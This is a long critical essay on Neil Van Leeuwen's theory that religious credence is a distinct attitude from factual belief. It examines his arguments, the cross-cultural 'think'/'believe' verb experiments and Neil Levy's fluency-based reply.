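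An attitude is vulnerable to special authority if it tends to disappear when the person realises that it contradicts what a special authority has said, and disappears because the authority said it. A class of attitudes is vulnerable if the attitudes in it meet this condition and people also tend to form new attitudes of that class on a special authority's word. Van Leeuwen cites people who left cults after their values conflicted with the guru's as support.

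The dismissal is weak evidence because it shows what a church expects of its employees, not why the congregation believes in the resurrection. The members may dismiss the pastor and still recite the same creed the following Sunday. Secular employers also have moral expectations. A school might dismiss a head teacher for dishonesty in her private life, but nobody would doubt the geography she had taught.

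Science has revered figures too. Van Leeuwen accepts that prestige influences factual beliefs, but he thinks this is a different kind of prestige. The history of physics gives him some support. Physicists revered Einstein, yet most of them kept quantum mechanics despite his objections because they judged that he hadn't made his case, which a special authority wouldn't have to do. But most people outside physics accept what eminent physicists tell them without being able to assess it, and Van Leeuwen would not want to call their beliefs about atoms religious credences for that reason.

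Not all believers defer to anointed people, either. A Protestant who checks the sermon against her Bible treats the text as the final authority. The theory could count scripture or God as the special authority, but then we would learn little from the pastor example, since neither can lose its position through an affair, as a pastor can.

### Why the properties might occur together

Van Leeuwen thinks there are reasons why religious credences have these three properties. People want their religion to orient them in situations that its existing stories don't cover, and they can extend the stories to those situations by elaborating on them. In the nineteenth century, for example, American evangelicals in the social gospel movement developed more detailed images of Christ to imitate. People also live in communities where special figures set the norms, so feeling that one is acting rightly tends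 to go with deferring to those figures. Finally, elaboration needs a starting point, which these authorities supply.

Deference to an authority and free elaboration are also linked outside religion. Devoted readers of a fantasy series often let the author settle what is true in its world, and write their own stories around that. But few of them think that they lead better lives by acting on the story. This example supports Van Leeuwen's view that there are reasons for the properties to occur together, but it also means that normative orientation must account for most of the difference between religion and fiction.

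Whether the three properties occur together is an empirical question, which Van Leeuwen answers in the 2014 paper with examples from separate communities. Edwards illustrates elaboration, the former cult members illustrate deference to a guru, and the priming experiments are supposed to illustrate a sense of acting rightly. Van Leeuwen cites no study that measured all three in the same people. A correlation between them across many believers and doctrines would be much better evidence of a cluster.

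### Strange doctrines as badges

In *The Trinity and the Light Switch*, Van Leeuwen recalls growing up in the Christian Reformed Church in Grand Rapids, Michigan, where his family attended services three times a week. He describes the church as a tribe that was always suspicious of outsiders. He observes that we sometimes explain why a man flipped a switch by saying he believes it is connected to the light, and at other times we say he must believe God is triune to belong to this church. He asks whether both cases typically involve the same attitude.

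Following Sosis and Alcorta (2003), Van Leeuwen argues that the strangeness of a doctrine makes professing it a credible sign of allegiance, just as pain makes re-enacting a martyr's suffering a credible sign. Someone who professes that bread becomes the flesh of Christ identifies himself as a Catholic, and few people would say it casually. A belief that everyone shares, such as that one rock is heavier than another, can't show which group a person belongs to.

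This gives him an explanation of why religious credences resist evidence. If the evidence compelled everybody to accept the Trinity, accepting it would no longer distinguish insiders from outsiders. And a member whose professed beliefs changed with the evidence would be, as Van Leeuwen puts it, "a poor group member". He concludes that a trait which would be a defect in a factual belief is useful in a credence. (The Trinity would not have set his family apart from their Catholic neighbours, who accept it too, but it does exclude Unitarians.)

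The signalling explanation, however, concerns what people profess, and a profession can express either attitude. A woman who says that the bread becomes flesh sends the same signal whether she factually believes it or holds it as a religious credence. Her church would presumably prefer a factual believer to someone who says the words only to belong. Signalling may explain why groups favour doctrines that outsiders find incredible, but it doesn't show that members take a special attitude to those doctrines.

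Dennett points out that some people would rather die than deny their religion. Van Leeuwen argues that their attitude must differ from factual belief, because he would at once deny that leaves grow on plants to save his life. But people also suffer rather than deny plain facts. A man who knows that his brother was at home on the night of a murder may go to prison rather than sign a statement saying otherwise. His belief is factual, and he refuses because signing would betray his brother. A martyr may likewise refuse because she factually believes that denying God would betray him.

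Van Leeuwen (2022), in *Two Concepts of Belief Strength*, distinguishes two things people mean by a strong belief: confidence that it is true and importance to the believer's identity. A belief can have one without the other. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has documented believers who often doubt that God exists, though their faith matters greatly to them. The distinction is useful whether or not religious credence and factual belief are different attitudes. Factual beliefs can also be central to someone's identity, such as a mother's belief that she has children.

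### Religion and pretend play

Van Leeuwen's *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023) opens with a story about four children whose games with dolls gradually turn into something like a religion, with a sacred text and rituals. The story illustrates his "imagination thesis", which holds that religious credence differs from factual belief in many of the same ways as the imagining behind pretend play does. He doesn't claim that worshippers are playing or insincere. On his account, credence is imagining that also defines a group's identity and activates sacred values.

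In the book, Van Leeuwen treats choice as a separate point of comparison because he regards both credence and imagining as in some sense voluntary. Sacred values are what people treat as inviolable, and treating the right things this way helps to show who belongs to the group. He adds that believers still know a sacred object is an ordinary wafer or doll and can easily think of it as unimportant outside the symbolic action. Catholic practice does not fit this last claim well, since churches keep consecrated wafers in a tabernacle after Mass and devout Catholics treat them with reverence there too.

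Pretence also involves knowing that what one pretends is false. A child who talks into a banana knows that it isn't a telephone. The anthropologist Jon Bialecki studied members of the Vineyard Church, a charismatic Christian movement, who sometimes describe an event as prophecy and at other times describe the same event as intuition. He calls this "double coding". Van Leeuwen interprets it as switching between two frameworks. But in Bialecki's account the members live with many possibilities, including that there is nothing transcendent at all. Unlike the child, they seem unsure which description is right.

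In a review of Van Leeuwen's book, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a more general difficulty. A person can believe that the earth is billions of years old and imagine that it is young without feeling any conflict, but he expects that religious people usually do feel a conflict between geology and the creation story. If they accept the geology, they reinterpret the story as myth or metaphor, and if they insist on the story, they reject the geology, as people do when two beliefs contradict each other. He allows that some people feel no such tension, such as someone at a Passover Seder who says that God spared the firstborn sons but would readily say elsewhere that it never happened.

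Van Leeuwen could suggest that the pressure is social, since a believer who accepts the geology may look disloyal to her church. That would explain why some people reject the science. It would not explain as well why others quietly reinterpret Genesis, which may lower their standing in the same church. Schwitzgebel presents his expectation as a conjecture that researchers could test, so the objection depends on how common the tension is.

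### Anything can be sacralised

The claim that anything can be sacralised extends the theory beyond religion to political and historical doctrines. Van Leeuwen points to the adverb "religiously", which can describe how someone does almost anything. Levy (2017) notes that Van Leeuwen classes ideological beliefs with religious ones.

The student in Cleveland and the committed Maoist, who both deny that Mao's policies caused a famine, show what this would involve. Suppose a historian shows them both the death records. The student is embarrassed and corrects himself. The Maoist says that enemies of the revolution forged them, names the agency responsible without evidence, and feels that he has done his duty by standing firm. When the Party later publishes the same figures, he accepts them. His attitude has all three marks of religious credence, although it doesn't concern a god or spirit.

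Even so, his change of mind has an ordinary explanation. He may think that the Party is well informed and that foreign historians lie. If so, he is treating the Party as an evidential authority and badly misjudging its reliability. It would set him apart if he accepted the Party's word while admitting that it had often been wrong about such figures.

Other philosophers explain differently why some convictions resist evidence, whatever their subject. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what it would be like to doubt that he had two hands, and found that he had no system of thought within which the doubt could exist. Philosophers call such assumptions hinges because many other beliefs depend on them. If religious and ideological convictions are hinges, this dependence explains why they resist evidence, and we don't have to compare them with imagining. Van Leeuwen grants that God's existence may be a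 hinge for some people. But believers can easily understand doubting that Jonah spent three days in a whale, so the story isn't a hinge for them. The Maoist's denial isn't one either, since he knows what it would mean for the famine to have happened.

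## The words "think" and "believe" in ordinary speech

If religious credence and factual belief differ as much as Van Leeuwen thinks, ordinary people may have noticed, since it helps to know whether a neighbour will give up a conviction when the facts go against it. They might then use different verbs for the two attitudes. In English, "Sam thinks Jesus is alive" sounds slightly odd compared with "Sam believes Jesus is alive". Researchers have tested whether speakers generally share this impression, in English and in four other languages.

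*Does “Think” Mean the Same Thing as “Believe”?*, by Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen, explains why the verbs might be informative. Even young children distinguish what someone imagines in play from what he believes. If there are also two kinds of belief, people can probably sense that difference too, and their choice of words may reveal it. The single-belief view gives no reason to expect a pattern in the verbs, but the researchers acknowledge that someone could accept the pattern and still deny, without contradiction, that there are two attitudes.

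### American English

They began with a collection of more than 520 million words of American speech and writing, in which "think" is about six times as common as "believe". To find which words tend to occur near each verb, they used a standard score that compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. The score is a logarithm to base two, so the usual threshold of 3 means that the words appear together eight times as often as they would by chance.

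Of the 113 words that passed the threshold with "believe", 14 were plainly religious, such as "God", "miracles" and "reincarnation". No religious word passed it with "think". Some form of "believe" came shortly before the phrase "that God is" 47 times, compared with 13 times for "think", even though "think" is much more common overall.

However, the words that went with "believe" also included "ghosts", "omens" and "astrology", and the researchers mention "UFOs", "Martians" and "bigfoot" as borderline cases. Bigfoot has little to do with worship, but many people deny that it exists, just as many deny that miracles happen. "Believe" may therefore be the verb for disputed claims in general.

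In the first experiment, 75 people completed 30 sentences with either "think" or "believe". They chose "believe" for 89% of the religious sentences, such as one about Jesus turning water into wine, and for 18% of the factual ones. Another 80 people filled the same blanks with any word they liked. They wrote a form of "believe" in 51% of the religious sentences and 8% of the factual ones.

The second result is less clear-cut because participants, who could write anything, used "think" no more often for facts than for religion. They used neither "think" nor "believe" in 34% of the religious sentences and 77% of the factual ones, which leaves about 15% for "think" in both cases. They often wrote "know" for facts, using it in 28% of the factual blanks but only 5% of the religious ones. Anyone who says Zane knows that Jesus turned water into wine agrees that Jesus did, and only 40% of these participants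 said that God exists. Their own opinions may therefore explain part of the gap.

The researchers' supplementary study included political convictions, for which people used "believe" more than for factual beliefs but less than for religious ones. If the verb marks an attitude, it seems to be one that comes in degrees or that some political convictions share. This would fit Van Leeuwen's view that people can sacralise anything, but also the idea that people use "believe" for whatever is in dispute.

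### Five countries

Some anthropologists think that "religious belief" is a Western, Christian idea, and that people elsewhere simply know that their gods and spirits exist. *To Believe Is Not to Think* (Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann, 2021) reports three studies in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu that tested whether the verb pattern is peculiar to the West. Most participants were Christian in Ghana and Vanuatu, Buddhist in Thailand, religiously unaffiliated in China, and either Christian or unaffiliated in the United States.

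The researchers chose a pair of verbs in each language with help from native speakers and anthropologists. They expected people to use each pair to draw the same distinction as the English verbs, but did not expect the meanings to match exactly.

In the first study, 344 people chose between "think" and "believe" to complete 25 sentences. Ten sentences had Christian or Buddhist content, and fifteen were about facts, such as Brazil being in South America or someone's father cooking noodles. In the second, 388 other people completed the same sentences in their own words. In the third, 328 people read short stories that placed the same belief in a religious or a non-religious setting, and then chose a verb. The table gives the coefficients for each site.

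| Site | Verbs | Choice of two verbs | Own words | Matched stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *think*, *believe* | .24 | .20 | .15 |
| Ghana (Fante) | *dwen*, *gye dzi* | .09 | .06 | .02 |
| Thailand (Thai) | *kit*, *chưa* | .27 | .14 | .15 |
| China (Mandarin) | *rènwéi*, *xiāngxìn* | .19 | .17 | .11 |
| Vanuatu (Bislama) | *ting*, *bilif* | .20 | .09 | .08 |
| All sites | | .20 | .13 | .10 |

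A positive coefficient means people used "believe", or its counterpart, more for religious attitudes than for matter-of-fact ones, and zero would mean no difference. Every figure in the table is statistically significant except the .02 for Ghana.

The size of the differences is harder to judge. The researchers report a logistic regression for the first study, and its coefficients would normally measure changes in the log odds. If they coded factual sentences as 0 and religious ones as 1, a coefficient of .20 would raise a 50% chance of choosing "believe" to only 55%. Yet in almost the same task, the earlier American participants chose "believe" 18% of the time for factual sentences and 89% for religious ones, and the American coefficient here is only a little above the average. The published figures may therefore be on another scale. They are safer for comparing sites and tasks than for judging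 how often people switch verbs.

### Two women who refuse aspirin

The matched stories are the most important part of the evidence because both stories in a pair report the same content. In one pair, Kerry and Terry both have frequent headaches, and both refuse the aspirin their friends offer. Kerry has taken courses at a medical school which teaches that drinking water cures headaches and aspirin doesn't. Terry belongs to the Church of Christ Scientist, which teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. At the end of each story, the participant chooses whether to say that the character refuses because she "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure.

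Heiphetz and colleagues had used an earlier version of this pair with 69 Americans, who chose "believe" for 74% of the religious stories and 38% of the factual ones. In that version, Kerry had taken aspirin many times and found that it didn't help, while Terry relied on what her church taught. People might therefore have picked "believes" only because Terry had learned her view from others. The later version is better because both women rely on an institution.

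Across the five countries, people were still more likely to choose "believe" or its counterpart after the religious stories (coefficient = .10, p = .010). This coefficient is half the one from the first study, in which the content also varied. If the two are on the same scale, content probably explains much of the original difference, but not all of it. The result for Vanuatu was only just significant (p = .049).

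In rural Ghana there was no sign of an effect (.02, p = .747). Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that the experimental procedure may explain this. People rarely write Fante, so an assistant had to read the questions aloud. In their small follow-up study, Ghanaian undergraduates did seem to distinguish the two kinds of story.

Their more interesting suggestion is that many people in Ghana, where talk of the supernatural is common, hold religious ideas in a more matter-of-fact way. This is compatible with the two-attitude theory, which describes what is typical and allows exceptions. But if a difference in verbs is evidence of two attitudes, and no difference is evidence that a community takes a factual attitude to religion, neither result could count against the theory. To support the suggestion, researchers would need to show separately that rural Ghanaians rely on religious ideas in practical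 matters more than, say, Americans do.

The Ghanaian results would also be expected if people chose the verb based on content alone. People there used *gye dzi* somewhat more for sentences with religious content, but no more for religious stories when the content was the same.

### Confidence, disagreement and Western culture

The researchers claim to exclude four other explanations. The first is that people say "believe" when the other person seems unsure. If so, the researchers argue, participants should have used "believe" more for obscure facts, such as the composition of bronze, than for famous ones, but they didn't. This test is indirect, because a participant may not know what bronze contains and still assume that the person named in the sentence is certain. Later experiments, in which participants rated the other person's certainty, provide better evidence against this explanation.

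A second possibility is that people say "believe" to distance themselves from a claim they reject, as in "he believes he's a genius". If so, Christians should use the verb more for Buddhist doctrines than for their own. Van Leeuwen and colleagues did not find this, and the devout Christians they sampled in Ghana and Vanuatu used it more for Christian doctrines than for Buddhist ones. This is strong evidence that the verb does not simply express the speaker's disagreement.

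But a Christian who accepts the resurrection knows that other people deny it, whereas she has probably never met anyone who denies that Brazil is in South America. The choice between "think" and "believe" may therefore reflect how disputed a claim is. Obscure facts don't test this possibility either, because hardly anyone disputes facts about bronze. The aspirin stories test it better, since the final claim is equally open to dispute in both stories. Even so, people may regard a church's teaching about prayer as more controversial than a medical school's teaching about water.

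The third explanation, religious content, cannot account for the matched stories in any simple way, because both end with the same words. But those words may express slightly different thoughts. Kerry presumably means that aspirin doesn't remove the cause of a headache, while Terry may mean that no drug can truly heal anyone, which is a religious claim. The result is secure only if the other stories avoid this ambiguity.

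The word "believe" could also come to mind simply by association. Churchgoers recite creeds and speak of believers, so a story that mentions a church may prompt the word, much as one that mentions a court might prompt "alleged". Heiphetz and colleagues cite the historian Wilfred Cantwell Smith's claim that "believe" meant roughly "hold dear" at the time of the King James Bible, and they take this as a sign that the verb still refers to a more personal attitude. But the verb's religious history could equally have left it with religious associations that have nothing to do with how anyone's mind works.

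Finally, the pattern does not seem to be peculiar to the West. Most of the evidence for this comes from Thailand and China, where people distinguished the matched stories in Thai and Mandarin, neither of which derives from English. Vanuatu and Ghana provide weaker evidence because both are overwhelmingly Christian, and *ting* and *bilif* come from English, since Bislama is an English-based creole.

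In four of the five sites, people who could use any word wrote "believe" or its counterpart more often than any other word for the religious sentences, so they evidently found it natural. This is evidence against the worry that the advisers built in the result by choosing whichever verb sounded religious as the counterpart of "believe".

### Believing out of loyalty

Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) extended the idea beyond religion in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean people's everyday understanding of what others think and want. The researchers asked 1,843 American adults about what they call epistemic beliefs, which serve to represent the world accurately, and nonepistemic beliefs, which serve some other purpose, such as loyalty or identity.

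In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity. Some participants read that Adam doubts the rumour because it doesn't fit what he knows of John, and that he would accept John's guilt if he saw strong evidence. Others read that Adam wants to be a loyal friend and would have trouble accepting John's guilt whatever the evidence. In both versions, Adam concludes that John did not steal the money. Three other pairs of stories concerned religious faith, a teacher's moral commitment to her students and a person's wish to be true to herself.

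The 383 participants in this first study were more likely to pick "believes" over "thinks" for characters like the loyal Adam (β = .888, p = .002; an odds ratio of about 2.4 on the usual coding). They were also more likely to reject a description of his belief as a probability (β = .527, p = .018), and they preferred to say that he "decided to believe" John was innocent rather than "decided whether to believe" it (β = .981, p < .001).

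Participants did not rate the two kinds of character as significantly different in certainty, and all three differences remained when the researchers controlled for certainty. Most of the stories didn't involve religion, so an association between churches and the word "believe" is unlikely to explain the whole result. But the stories explicitly describe how the two Adams differ. The results therefore show that a person's motives and openness to evidence affect which verb people choose when these are pointed out, but not how often people notice them on their own.

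The second study reversed the direction and tested what people infer from the two verbs. Two people tell a survey company the same thing, for instance that there is alien life on earth, but one says "I believe" and the other "I think". Participants judged the one who said "I think" more likely to have followed the evidence, to care about accuracy and to change his mind if he met contrary evidence.

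The researchers made a difference likely by telling participants that one of the two would change his mind and the other wouldn't, and asking them to guess which. Participants also thought that the one who said "I believe" was considerably more certain. This counts against the suggestion that "believe" signals doubt, but the difference in certainty could itself explain the guesses, since we expect a more certain person to be harder to persuade, whatever kind of belief he has.

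The researchers tried to control for this by fitting a statistical model that included certainty and testing the ratings it predicted. But in an ordinary linear model, a group's average predicted rating equals its average actual rating. So the procedure would not remove the influence of certainty unless they calculated what people would have answered if both speakers had seemed equally certain.

In the third study, participants guessed which of the two had later performed some action. The success of some actions depended on the belief being true, such as giving $1,000 anonymously to research on threats from aliens. Other actions were symbolic, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. Participants linked the symbolic actions more strongly with "I believe" than they did the other actions (β = .567 on a seven-point scale, p = .010). The difference shrank to .427 but remained significant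 when the researchers controlled for certainty, this time in the regression.

On average, though, people thought that someone who said "I believe" was more likely than someone who said "I think" to have taken practical action and to have made public gestures. The difference was larger for public gestures. This contrast is much weaker than the one between a belief that guides action everywhere and a credence that guides it only in its own setting.

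### Does the content explain the verbs?

Levy replies in a footnote to *Belief and the failure to act or infer* that people choose the verb in response to the content of the belief, not the nature of the attitude. The paper is a commentary on Joseph Sommer, who, like Levy, thinks that belief is a single kind of state. Sommer attributes the apparent differences between beliefs to how widely the evidence for them is scattered, but concedes that this "cannot readily explain" the verbs. Levy refers readers to his *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) for his argument about the verbs. His general claim there is that content explains many, but far from all, of the cases in which religious people don't act or reason as believers should.

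Levy's reply works well for the sentences about Jesus and George Washington, which differ in content, and fairly well for rural Ghana. It doesn't work for the matched stories if "content" means what the final clause reports. Kerry and Terry are both supposed to hold that aspirin is not a cure, yet people in four countries still tended to use different verbs for them.

He could extend the reply to the beliefs behind the reported one. Terry's view of aspirin rests on a view about prayer, and a person's reasons are part of what she believes. This plausibly explains the aspirin stories, but it fits Adam less well. The loyal Adam and the open-minded Adam both know John, and both conclude that he is innocent. They differ mainly in what they care about and what they would do if they saw proof. Neither difference is part of the content of Adam's belief about John, so people's choice of verb does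 depend on something besides content.

But two beliefs can have different motives and still be the same kind of attitude. Vesga and colleagues discuss the "masked" view, on which people recognise only one kind of belief and think that feelings or loyalties sometimes interfere with it. On this view, the loyal Adam has an ordinary belief, but his affection keeps the evidence from changing it. The researchers admit that they did not design their studies to exclude this possibility. They object that many people regard loyalty as a good reason for a belief, and even judge a loyal belief more justified than one that follows the evidence, which would be strange if those people saw loyalty as a distortion. But a person can approve of a bias. We may admire a mother for being the last to accept that her son is guilty, without supposing that her trust in him is a special kind of mental state.

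### From two verbs to two attitudes

People tend to use different verbs for religious and factual beliefs. This tendency appears in all five countries studied when the beliefs differ in content, and in four of them when the content is the same. Rural Ghana may be an exception.

It is less clear whether people recognise two attitudes. English speakers tend to say "house" when they discuss the roof and "home" when they discuss what a place means to someone, but nobody thinks these are two kinds of building. "Think" and "believe" could work the same way, with "believe" drawing attention to how much a belief matters to the person who holds it.

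Vesga and colleagues have the best evidence that people recognise more than this, since their participants inferred from the verb how someone would treat evidence and act. Westra's *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* had already developed a similar idea, that people have both an epistemic and a symbolic concept of belief. However, the three signs that Vesga and colleagues measured were only modestly correlated. The researchers suggest that people may place beliefs along several dimensions, which resembles Van Leeuwen's picture of attitudes as clusters, and do not insist that people divide beliefs into two kinds.

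Even if people do recognise two attitudes, they could be wrong. Some widespread, untaught expectations about how objects move are false. Van Leeuwen and his colleagues reply that people's understanding of minds exists to predict behaviour, so a distinction that people in many cultures draw probably corresponds to something real. That is reasonable, but the distinction might instead correspond to differences in how certain people are, how much they care or whom they want to please.

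Vesga and colleagues mention two people from a study by Metz and others (2018). One wrote that because of his upbringing "I believe we were created by a God", and the other that as a biologist "I think" human origins have to do with evolution. If these are two different attitudes, the first person should be less likely than the second to revise his view in response to evidence, and should rely on it in fewer settings. The verb experiments do not test this, because nearly all the participants were describing invented characters, and the researchers did not measure how participants revised or used their own beliefs.

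## The reply that only the contents differ

Many people who study evolution at college go on reasoning as if each species had a fixed inner nature. They accept the theory but find it hard to think with, and nobody concludes from this that they have a special attitude to biology. Levy (2017), in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, argues that much religious belief works in the same way. On this view, a churchgoer who acts on Monday as if God were not watching may have an ordinary belief that he is watching, but find it hard to use in her thinking.

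### Levy's argument

Levy and Van Leeuwen agree that religious people often don't act on their doctrines, or reason from them, in the ways one would expect. Van Leeuwen attributes this to a difference in attitude. Levy replies that nonreligious beliefs also guide people only in some contexts, while beliefs about gods and spirits often guide people in every context. If he is right on both counts, knowing that a belief is religious doesn't tell us how much its influence depends on context, so this dependence isn't evidence of a separate religious attitude.

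Levy thinks intuitiveness is a better predictor. An idea is intuitive, in his sense, if it seems true to the person considering it. That depends a great deal on processing fluency, which is how easily she can recall, understand and think with the idea. According to Levy, fluency depends on how hard the idea is to imagine, how central it is to her other beliefs, and how closely it bears on how she sees herself. Context affects fluency too, since a church can bring to mind an idea that a supermarket doesn't.

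So it is slightly inaccurate to say that, for Levy, only the contents differ. A midwife and an accountant may both believe that a certain drug speeds up labour, but the midwife will think of it more readily. Levy still denies that they have two kinds of belief.

Fluency is not itself an attitude, even though Van Leeuwen defines an attitude as a way of processing ideas, because fluency varies within a single attitude. Most people can easily imagine a triangle but can't easily imagine a figure with a thousand sides, and both are cases of imagining. The two theories therefore make different claims. If Levy is right, religious ideas that are easy to use should guide people as widely as everyday beliefs do, and difficult ideas about ordinary facts should often go unused.

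### Knowing the science without using it

Levy's main evidence that some facts are difficult to represent comes from science. People who studied evolution in college often draw conclusions that conflict with the theory. For example, someone who thinks of a species as having an essence may suppose that giraffes evolved long necks because every giraffe's neck grew a little longer than its parents'. According to the theory, necks lengthened because longer-necked giraffes left more offspring. Levy says that such people don't reject evolution but find its claims difficult to represent.

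Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) looked for this conflict by asking students to judge quickly whether statements were true and timing their answers. Intuition and science agree about some statements, such as that the moon goes round the earth, and disagree about others, such as that the earth goes round the sun. The students were slower and less accurate when the two disagreed. This suggests that the intuitive idea survives alongside the scientific one and that people have to suppress it. According to Levy, even scientists show signs of having to suppress it.

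These findings establish that a person can sincerely accept a factual claim and still fail to use it when she has to think fast. The religious cases go further. A student who takes longer to agree that the earth goes round the sun usually still gets it right, and with more time she could work out what follows from it. Van Leeuwen's once-a-week Christian fails to use the idea that God is watching, despite having all week to remember it.

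Levy also finds effects of fluency in everyday judgements. People prefer a bet on an even number to a bet on 1, 4 or 6, though each wins on three of a die's six faces. This is a good example of ease affecting judgement, but it doesn't involve anyone using a belief in one setting and ignoring it in another.

Levy supports the claim that some religious ideas guide people widely by pointing to creationist ideas about how species arise, which people have to inhibit to reason scientifically. The example is weakened by the fact that even scientists show signs of inhibiting these ideas, and many of them presumably have no religious belief in creation. They may instead be inhibiting an untaught expectation about living things, like the ones about moving objects that Van Leeuwen calls close cousins of factual belief. The Vezo, who take their ancestors into account when they build a house or choose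 a spouse, are a better example for Levy.

### The physicist and the playground

*Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Van Leeuwen's 2017 reply to Levy, contrasts two models of a believer who doesn't act on her religion. Levy's model is a physicist who knows the formula for how far an object falls in a given time, but doesn't use it to catch a ball because the calculation takes too long. Van Leeuwen's model is a child on a playground, whose imaginings stop guiding her when the game stops. Similarly, an airline passenger who is daydreaming that he is a doctor doesn't get up when the crew asks for one, because although he understands the idea and it bears on the request, he is only imagining it.

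Van Leeuwen objects that popular religious ideas are not difficult in the way physics is. None of the articles on fluency that Levy cites is about religion. Much research in the cognitive science of religion suggests that ideas about gods spread because they suit the mind's intuitive systems. A typical god is "minimally counterintuitive", which means that people think of it as a person with a few exceptional traits, such as knowing everyone's secrets. Van Leeuwen grants that theologians' doctrines are unintuitive, but he thinks anyone can understand the idea that God is watching.

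This is a strong objection to treating all religious ideas like the physicist's formula, but Levy can answer it from the same research. The idea of God that comes easily is of someone like a person, who can't watch everybody at once. Barrett and Keil's students professed that God can do many things at the same time but remembered him as helping people one after another. If a churchgoer intuitively pictures God with these limits, she may feel unobserved at home on a Monday because, in that picture, he is attending to something else.

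Van Leeuwen relies partly on experiments in which analytic thinking reduced religious belief, but the best known of these failed to replicate. He also cites psychologists who study disfluency and say it tends to make people think analytically. Levy's view would then imply that mentioning God in an ordinary setting prompts analytic thought, when in fact it prompts religious thought. But Levy holds that context changes fluency, and a mention of God is part of the context. The mention could make the idea of God easier to use, leaving no disfluency to prompt analysis.

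### What changes when the call to prayer ends

The Moroccan shopkeepers are Van Leeuwen's best example against Levy. While the call to prayer was audible, every shopkeeper chose the most charitable option. Fewer than half of those who answered in the twenty minutes after a call chose it. Van Leeuwen argues that the idea of a watching God can't have become hard to process so quickly. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist whose work on fluency Levy cites extensively, told Van Leeuwen he didn't find such a rapid change plausible either.

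Levy can answer that fluency includes how easily an idea comes to mind as well as how easily it is understood. The call to prayer could simply remind shopkeepers of God, as a speed camera reminds a driver of the limit, and its effect could fade as quickly as that of other reminders.

This answer gives up the comparison with physics, because the physicist hasn't forgotten her formula, and reminding her wouldn't help her catch the ball. If Levy explains some lapses by difficulty and others by forgetting, he needs to say in advance which explanation applies to which case. Otherwise his account can fit almost any result, as Van Leeuwen's can if Van Leeuwen decides afterwards what counted as a religious setting.

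Van Leeuwen also cites Edelman (2009), a study of online pornography purchases in the United States. By his summary, people in predominantly Christian states look at less pornography than other Americans on Sundays and more during the rest of the week. He points out that the idea that God disapproves is just as easy to understand on Monday. But the figures compare states, so they don't show that the people who abstain on Sunday are the same ones who look at more during the week. Even if they are the same people, those who spend Sunday at church with their families have less opportunity to look at pornography that day.

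### Are Levy's examples factual beliefs?

Van Leeuwen also objects that Levy misunderstands the term "factual belief". Van Leeuwen uses it as a technical term for states that have the three properties in his theory. Typical contents are that dogs have teeth or that one's house has two outside doors. He argues that some of Levy's examples don't fit. The belief that a task was dull is partly an evaluation, an estimate of how likely one is to buy an unusual pet such as a ferret or a gibbon depends on one's own preferences, and a preference for betting on an even number is not a belief. Better examples would be that one completed a task, that ferrets are animals and that a die has six sides.

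Some of these distinctions are reasonable, but they don't cover science. The claim that species evolved from common ancestors is neither an evaluation nor a preference. If a biology graduate's acceptance of it lacks one of the three properties, Van Leeuwen has to say either that she doesn't factually believe it or that she does but makes mistakes in using it. He has allowed for both kinds of answer. In 2014 he said that theoretical, political and metaphysical beliefs might turn out to be further attitudes. In reply to his critics, he grants that scientists can fail to act on a factual belief that conflicts with their intuitions.

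Van Leeuwen compares belief to jade, a name that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They would still be different minerals if a dealer found a green stone that was neither. In the same way, Levy can't refute the distinction between factual belief and religious credence by finding a belief that is neither. But if most stones called jade were unlike either mineral, we would learn little about jade by dividing it into those two. Van Leeuwen accepts that anyone who classes a belief as something other than factual must show which properties of factual belief it lacks and which special features it has. So far he has tried to do this mainly for religion.

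Levy and Van Leeuwen therefore disagree partly about where to look for a simple explanation. Levy attributes lapses in religion, science and everyday judgement to one set of causes acting on one attitude. Van Leeuwen groups religious credence with imagining and hypothesis, and explains why all three are confined to particular settings. Each theory unifies things that the other treats separately, so simplicity alone doesn't favour either.

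### Van Leeuwen's three predictions

In the same reply, Van Leeuwen proposes three ways to test his view. He predicts that communities will widely set apart places and times for religion, such as shrines, temples and holidays, because people tend to stop using religious ideas elsewhere. He thinks nothing in Levy's view predicts this. But people also build war memorials and hold an annual day of remembrance, and nobody thinks they stop factually believing in the war on other days. If religious ideas were simply hard to keep in mind, people would have just as good a reason to build places that remind them.

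He also predicts that worshippers won't confuse what a sacred object physically is with what their religion says it is. Catholics who say they are receiving the body of Christ, for example, don't expect to taste flesh. He argues that if religious and factual beliefs were all of one kind, as Levy holds, we should if anything expect confusion. This doesn't follow. A border guard believes that a passport is a paper booklet and that it entitles its owner to enter the country. Both beliefs are factual, yet she doesn't confuse the passport's physical properties with its legal force.

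Some people have suggested to Van Leeuwen that Catholics expect no flesh because their church distinguishes a thing's substance from its appearances. He answers that most Catholics have never heard of this distinction, so it can't explain what they expect. But a child preparing for her first communion can learn that the wafer will still taste like bread without learning any metaphysics. The prediction may well be correct, but it would not help us choose between the two theories.

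Van Leeuwen's last prediction is that researchers will eventually find different patterns of brain activity for religious credence and factual belief. He cites Fondevila and colleagues (2015), who recorded the brain's electrical responses to sentences. By his account, responses to sentences about supernatural things were more like responses to metaphors than to literal statements. He calls this suggestive but wants much more evidence. The main difficulty is that the sentences differed in content. A sentence about a talking mountain may resemble a metaphor to any reader, whatever her attitude. A better experiment would present the same sentence to people who factually believe it and to people who hold it as a religious credence. Sam Harris and colleagues (2009), who also studied the brain, hold that religious and ordinary belief are the same attitude, but Van Leeuwen considers their interpretation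 of their data highly tendentious.

### The Factual Belief Fallacy

A student named Ty suggested to Van Leeuwen that true beliefs might not be valuable. He imagined a usually late banker who would arrive on time if he falsely believed a meeting started fifteen minutes earlier than it did. Van Leeuwen answered that the false belief helps only because the banker has many true ones. He knows how to read a clock, which room the meeting is in and that he works at the bank.

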